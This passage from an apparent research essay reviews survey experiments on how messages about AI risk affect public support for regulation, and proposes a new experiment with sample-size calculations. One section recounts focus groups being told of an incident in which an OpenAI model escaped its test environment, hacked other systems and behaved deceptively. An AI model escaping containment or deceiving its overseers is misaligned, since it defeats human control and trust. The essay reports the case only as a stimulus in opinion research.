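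Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages and asked which was most likely to make the person act, for example by signing a petition, and which was least likely to. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and those about extinction did worst overall, though they ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

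This method forces people to choose, which helps a campaigner who has room for only one message. But it measures only how the messages compare with one another. The ranking could have been the same if all 18 had made people more willing to act, or if all 18 had made them less willing. Because the study had no group that read no message, it can't show whether the messages about jobs built any support or whether those about extinction reduced it.

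Although jobs ranked highest among the themes, people in their focus groups rarely connected losing work to AI with politics. They cared deeply about it, but often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A campaign about jobs may therefore need to explain what a law could do, or its audience may respond by seeking training instead.

Trippenbach and colleagues have a related worry that campaigns on immediate harms to children could end in weak measures, such as parental controls for chatbots, that calm the public without making AI companies more accountable. They hope concern about children will lead to independent audits and testing before release, which would also help against larger dangers. Their data can't show which outcome is more likely, because they didn't test whether offering people parental controls changes their views on audits.

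### Fear, hope and belief in regulation

Another experiment compared different tones. The researcher randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles, all of which explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. One article focused on the danger, another on promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

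The frightening article raised both perceived risk and support for a six-month pause on some AI development the most. Among its readers, 9% gave the risk of extinction the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the control group.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article raised it most, apparently because its readers had more confidence that regulation would work and found the article more credible. However, the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. The study also used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone could have caused the differences. The researcher describes the study as exploratory and highly imperfect.

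The result still fits protection motivation theory, and it is weak evidence against false reassurance. Reading that others were already working on the problem could have convinced people that they need not worry about regulation, but their support for it was no lower than in the control group or among those who read only about the danger.

Hope about solutions seems to affect people differently from optimism about AI. In an online experiment about AI's effects on the environment, positive messages lowered support for regulation and negative ones raised it. A writer who wants to encourage readers without weakening their support for regulation should therefore express hope about the rules rather than about AI. Neither experiment gave people advice on protecting themselves, so it is unclear whether telling people they can cope would affect them more like hope about regulation or good news about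 AI.

### A real incident in the focus groups

The research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026, and summarised them in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they listened to it. The script began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks, and ended with six specific policies, including government testing, mandatory incident reporting and a switch for turning AI off in a crisis.

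In July, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from the heads of AI companies. This convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them.

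The incident may well have caused the difference between the rounds, but Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It named no sponsor and published no percentages or participant numbers, so its findings are best treated as useful impressions.

The July groups supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. For this audience, describing the danger more vividly may therefore add little support for the rules, though it could affect how much people care about them. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific rules than "more regulation" in general. Researchers who ask only whether people want AI regulated could miss this difference.

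### What people say and what they sign

The largest of these experiments also measured something closer to political action. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) studied 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They randomly assigned people to read either no statement or one of three by a fictitious politician about how AI and automation would affect the economy. The politician promised to promote the technology in the optimistic statement, to protect workers from it in the pessimistic one, and to do both in the balanced one.

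All participants then said whether politicians should intervene. They could also choose one of three petitions to support, and the survey ended with a link to sign it on Change.org. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign.

| Statement | Change in demand for intervention | Change in willingness to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Down 2.6 points | Down 3.0 points |
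| Balanced | Up 4.0 points | Down 3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | Up 6.7 points | No significant change |

The balanced statement made people want more intervention but less willing to sign anything. A researcher who had asked only about intervention would have concluded that the statement worked. Battiston and colleagues found that the statements mostly weakened people's prior beliefs. This may explain the result, since people who have just heard both sides may agree that something should be done but no longer feel sure what.

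About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. The researchers couldn't match signatures to statements, so the table shows effects on intentions only. When they surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between opinion and action. In two experiments with 14,779 people, chatbots tried to change people's attitudes and to persuade them to take actions such as signing real petitions and giving money to charity. They succeeded at both, but the size of the change in attitudes did not predict the size of the change in behaviour. A checklist could therefore reduce the number of people who campaign for AI rules without changing opinions about those rules, as Hirschman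 worried, or it could do the reverse.

### Personal harm is not the same as self-protection

Campaigners often advise making AI risk personal. They can use a message about the reader's own job or child to call for a law, even though such a message can look like self-protection framing.

| Harm to the reader | Message that asks for self-protection | Message that asks for a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a job | Learn skills that AI can't yet replace | Support a law that makes employers fund retraining |
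| A child harmed by a chatbot | Turn on parental controls | Support mandatory safety tests for chatbots that children use |

The tests described so far don't vary whether messages call for individual preparedness or collective governance. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs and children did well. This shows which harms people respond to, but not whether they prefer retraining or regulation.

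Evidence is mixed on whether personal relevance itself builds support for policy. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and others that showed workers videos of AI doing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. In Battiston and colleagues' own experiment, the pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention without making people significantly more worried about their own jobs, which suggests that people can want a policy because of what they expect to happen to others.

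Personalising a message may also have no effect. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), 1,654 people read either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter in the voice of someone from the future. The letters did not increase support for climate policy or donations compared with the report, and the more personal letters did no better than the others.

In *The As-If Machine* (2026), Americans worked with an AI on a story in which they had to wait 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. The patient can do little except wait or want the funding back, so the experiment makes the harm personal without including self-protection. A study of AI risk messages would need to do the same to separate the effects of personal harm and self-protection.

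*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) comes closest to testing a self-protection message. Participants were randomly assigned to see a warning or no warning before a chatbot tried to change their minds. Afterwards they answered questions about the topic, their trust in AI and the conversation. The warning gave some protection against persuasion. Participants were not asked whether they wanted rules on persuasive chatbots, so the experiment does not show whether feeling forewarned made them less interested in regulation.

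### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to compare self-protection advice about AI with an appeal for a policy. An experiment could make this comparison by randomly combining three elements in a short article.

| Element | Versions |
|---|---|
| The danger | A long blackout caused by an AI-assisted cyberattack, or a loss of control over AI that nobody survives |
| Household advice | None, a checklist like those in the guides to preparing for AI, or the same checklist with a plain account of what it can't do |
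| Policy information | None, or an explanation of how mandatory testing would work and how citizens could help bring it about |

This makes 12 articles. Unrelated text would be added to keep them all about the same length. Another group would read nothing about AI, to show the effect of the warning by itself.

The explanations of crowding out predict different results. If risk compensation is the cause, the checklist should lower support for testing when the danger is a blackout but not when nobody would survive. If the checklist lowers support in both cases, readers are probably taking false comfort from it, and explaining its limits should restore their support, just as support for the carbon tax recovered when people were told how little the green energy default would achieve. If the checklist raises support and also makes the danger seem likelier, that would favour risk salience. If people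 turn to private preparation because they see no way to influence the government, the checklist should lower support less when it appears with the policy information.

Participants should have to give something up to support the policy. They could say whether they would still want mandatory testing if it added $10 a month to their bills, and decide how much of a small cash bonus to give to a group campaigning for it. They should also be able to write to their representative through a link that records which article they read, because Battiston and colleagues couldn't connect signatures with statements. Questions about survival, the likelihood of the danger and whether citizens can change policy should come after these choices, since asking about survival first could change people's answers.

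The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 70% of people support mandatory testing when they read no advice and 65% do when they read the checklist. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two levels of support. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that if the checklist had no effect, the experiment would wrongly find one only one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so that the experiment would detect a real fall of this size four times in five. Here the first bracket squared is 7.84, the second is 0.21 + 0.2275 = 0.4375, and the squared difference is 0.0025. The answer is about 1,370 people in each group.

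| Fall to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Support from 70% to 60% | About 350 |
| Support from 70% to 65% | About 1,370 |
| Support from 70% to 68% | About 8,400 |
| Petition signing from 3% to 2% | About 3,800 |

The experiment on fear and hope had about 300 people in each group. An experiment that size would detect a fall from 70% to 65% only about one time in four, so finding no effect would be weak evidence that there is none. An experiment designed to detect a five-point fall in opinion would probably still miss the fall in petition signing in the last row, even though the campaign would lose a third of its signatures.

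In the full design, researchers could compare two kinds of household advice for one danger by combining the articles with and without policy information. They would need about 685 people per article, or 8,220 for all 12, which is fewer than Battiston and colleagues recruited. Showing that the checklist lowers support in the case of one danger but not the other would take more people. If support fell by five points for the blackout and not at all for the loss of control, researchers would need about 2,690 people for each combination of danger and advice, or roughly 16,000 in total.

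Researchers should also question people again several weeks later, since the effects in Battiston and colleagues' experiment disappeared within about two months. If 70% of participants came back, each group would have to start with about 1,960 people to end with 1,370. To test the effect of being prepared, researchers could send emergency kits to a random subset of households and compare their later support for mandatory testing with that of the other households.
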